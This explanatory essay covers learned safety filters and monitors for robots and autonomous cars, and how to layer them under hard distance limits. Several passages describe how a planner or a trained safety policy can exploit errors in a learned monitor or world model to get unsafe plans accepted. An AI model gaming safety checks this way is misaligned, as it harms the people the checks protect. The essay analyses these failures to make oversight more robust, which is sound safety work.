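A world model can be confidently wrong about scenes unlike those in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) adds a measure of the world model's uncertainty about its predictions. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold set using recorded data, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure and steers the robot away from it. This should catch many unfamiliar hazards, but the model can still be wrong when its uncertainty is low. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar may also do very little in a new kitchen.

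The original filter is also limited to the one kind of failure it learned. *AnySafe* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) lets a person supply a picture of what the robot should avoid. The margin then depends on how similar the predicted latent state is to that picture, so a new picture changes what the same filter avoids. The person has to trust that the model's measure of similarity matches their own judgment. A picture of a cup over a laptop might lead the robot to avoid the cup, the laptop or that corner of the table.

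*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop et al., 2025) addresses the uneven values of a learned margin. The original filter does nothing until V reaches the threshold and then takes over completely. A control barrier function intervenes more gradually by limiting how much of the remaining margin an action may use up. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the robot would otherwise take. If the margin is 0.5 and each step must preserve at least 90% of it, any action that leaves 0.45 or more is allowed.

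A substitute for the distance works only if slightly riskier actions get slightly lower values. A classifier's margin tends to stay near its maximum across safe states and then drop suddenly at the edge of failure, so nearly every action looks equally good until failure is imminent.

The team added a penalty for steep changes in the margin during training. The penalty needs no labels beyond "safe" and "failed". They also trained V on the actions that the working controller tends to take. V had previously learned mostly from the safety policy, which might never grasp the bag and so gave little information about how risky different grasps are.

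The robot finished the task without a spill in 38% of hardware runs with the original filter and in 80% with the new one. The original filter's rate was low partly because it could prevent a spill by stopping the robot from lifting the bag, so a count of spills alone is an incomplete measure of a filter.

They also prove a limit on how steep V can be:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max{1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ·L_f)}

L_V and L_ℓ are the steepest rates of change of V and of the margin. L_f is the largest factor by which one time step can multiply the difference between two nearby states, and γ is a constant just below 1 that gives less weight to the distant future. The team concludes that a smooth V requires a smooth margin. The formula proves only that a smooth margin is enough, although their plots for the simulated car support the stronger claim. The formula also applies only when γ·L_f is below 1. If γ is 0.99,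 differences between states would have to grow by no more than about 1% per step, which seems unlikely for a bag that is about to slip.

Even a smooth margin is not a distance, because its values have no unit and a state with a margin of 0.4 is not necessarily twice as far from a spill as one with a margin of 0.2.

### Hand-written and learned margins compared

| | Hand-written margin | Learned margin |
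|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Hazards that someone can express as a formula | Hazards that people can recognize in recordings |
| Auditability | An inspector can read the formula and recalculate any value | An inspector can test the margin but can't read it |
| New conditions | The formula stays the same, but its assumptions may no longer hold | The value may be wrong in ways that are hard to predict |
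| Resistance to search | An optimizer can exploit whatever the formula leaves out | An optimizer can also exploit scattered errors |

The main reason to learn a margin is to cover hazards whose distance can't be specified by hand. But a learned margin still covers only hazards that somebody recorded and labelled, and examples of serious harm are scarce because a team can't cause it deliberately to collect data, the way it can spill 150 bags of sweets. A learned monitor for school buses would therefore have to rely on simulation, near misses or the traffic rule itself instead of recordings of children being run over.

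Hand-written margins are clearly easier to audit. The separation distance for a robot arm has six terms, and an inspector who doubts one of them can measure it. For a learned margin, the closest equivalent is a record of the training data, the labels and the results on test cases that the developers did not choose. Such a record can justify trust in a learned measure, and results from thousands of outcomes have begun to do so for Jiao and colleagues' driving measure and the CONCERN score for hospital patients. A filter tested with 15 runs per condition has far less evidence behind it.

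The difference in new conditions is less clear. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on a car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting monitor classified a state as doomed if the car had to turn right to escape. This was wrong, but it erred on the side of safety. The opposite error is just as possible, since a model that has only seen dry floors will probably predict that the robot can stop on a wet one. A braking formula makes the same mistake if nobody updates its value for grip, but an inspector can see that value and ask about it. The filter still worked with bags of different colours and a different tabletop, although the robot replayed the same unsafe movement in all of those tests.

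An optimizer can exploit errors in both kinds of measure, and learned margins are probably more vulnerable. People can often find a formula's loopholes, such as the infinite TTC of the tailgating cars, by reading the formula, but a learned margin can have errors anywhere among its 98,304 numbers. Even at the 1.4% miss rate from the simulated car test, a planner that proposed 100 doomed plans would have a 75% chance of getting at least one past the learned margin, if the errors were independent.

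The method also uses an optimizer, which trains the safety policy by searching for high values within the world model. If the world model wrongly predicts that a movement is harmless, the policy can learn to prefer it. For the simulated car, the team limited each imagined run to 25 steps and started it from a recorded image, which limits how far the search can drift from the data.

### A distance limit with a learned monitor above it

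The two kinds of margin miss different hazards, so it makes sense to use both. A simple distance limit applies at all times, and a learned monitor can slow or stop the machine earlier. The monitor must never be able to permit anything the distance limit forbids.

Suppose 100 of a robot's next 10,000 movements would hit a person and another 200 would spill something. A distance limit catches 99 of the collisions and none of the spills, while a learned monitor catches 80 of the collisions and 150 of the spills. Together they catch at least 99 collisions and 150 spills. If the monitor replaced the distance limit, the robot would hit a person 20 times instead of once.

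Using a monitor alongside the distance limit causes more false alarms. If the distance limit wrongly stops 1% of safe movements and the monitor 3%, the robot may stop unnecessarily in up to 4% of them. Adding more monitors makes this worse, and people who get tired of the stops will look for a way to switch off one of the checks. It is better to keep the distance limit on a separate circuit or program, so that a change to the monitor can't affect it.

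The two layers can also conflict. If a person reaches toward an arm carrying a full cup over a laptop, the distance limit stops the arm, and the sudden stop may spill the water. The stop should still take priority, because a burn or a broken finger is worse than a ruined laptop. The designer can reduce the conflict by limiting the arm's speed whenever it carries a liquid, so it can stop without spilling.

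Waymo's construction-zone recall shows why engineers should write down this order of priorities and test it. The June update changed the order, but it could help only if the car recognized the closure. Engineers need to test separately whether the car recognizes a closure and whether it then follows the order, using cones, signs and a slow vehicle ahead that the car would normally change lanes to pass.

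The same principle applies to remote supervisors. In Austin, a single mistaken "No" released a car that had stopped correctly. Someone has to be able to clear a false alarm, or the car will block the road. But when the cameras still detect an extended stop arm, the software could require a second person to agree before the car moves. The second check would take a few seconds, while the car is already stopped.

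Where no monitor is reliable enough yet, the owner can keep the machine away from the hazard altogether. Waymo did this when it suspended freeway driving, and California's ban stays in place until the company shows it has fixed the problem. The restriction also keeps the cars off freeways without roadworks, but it requires only a map, and a regulator can easily check whether the company complies.
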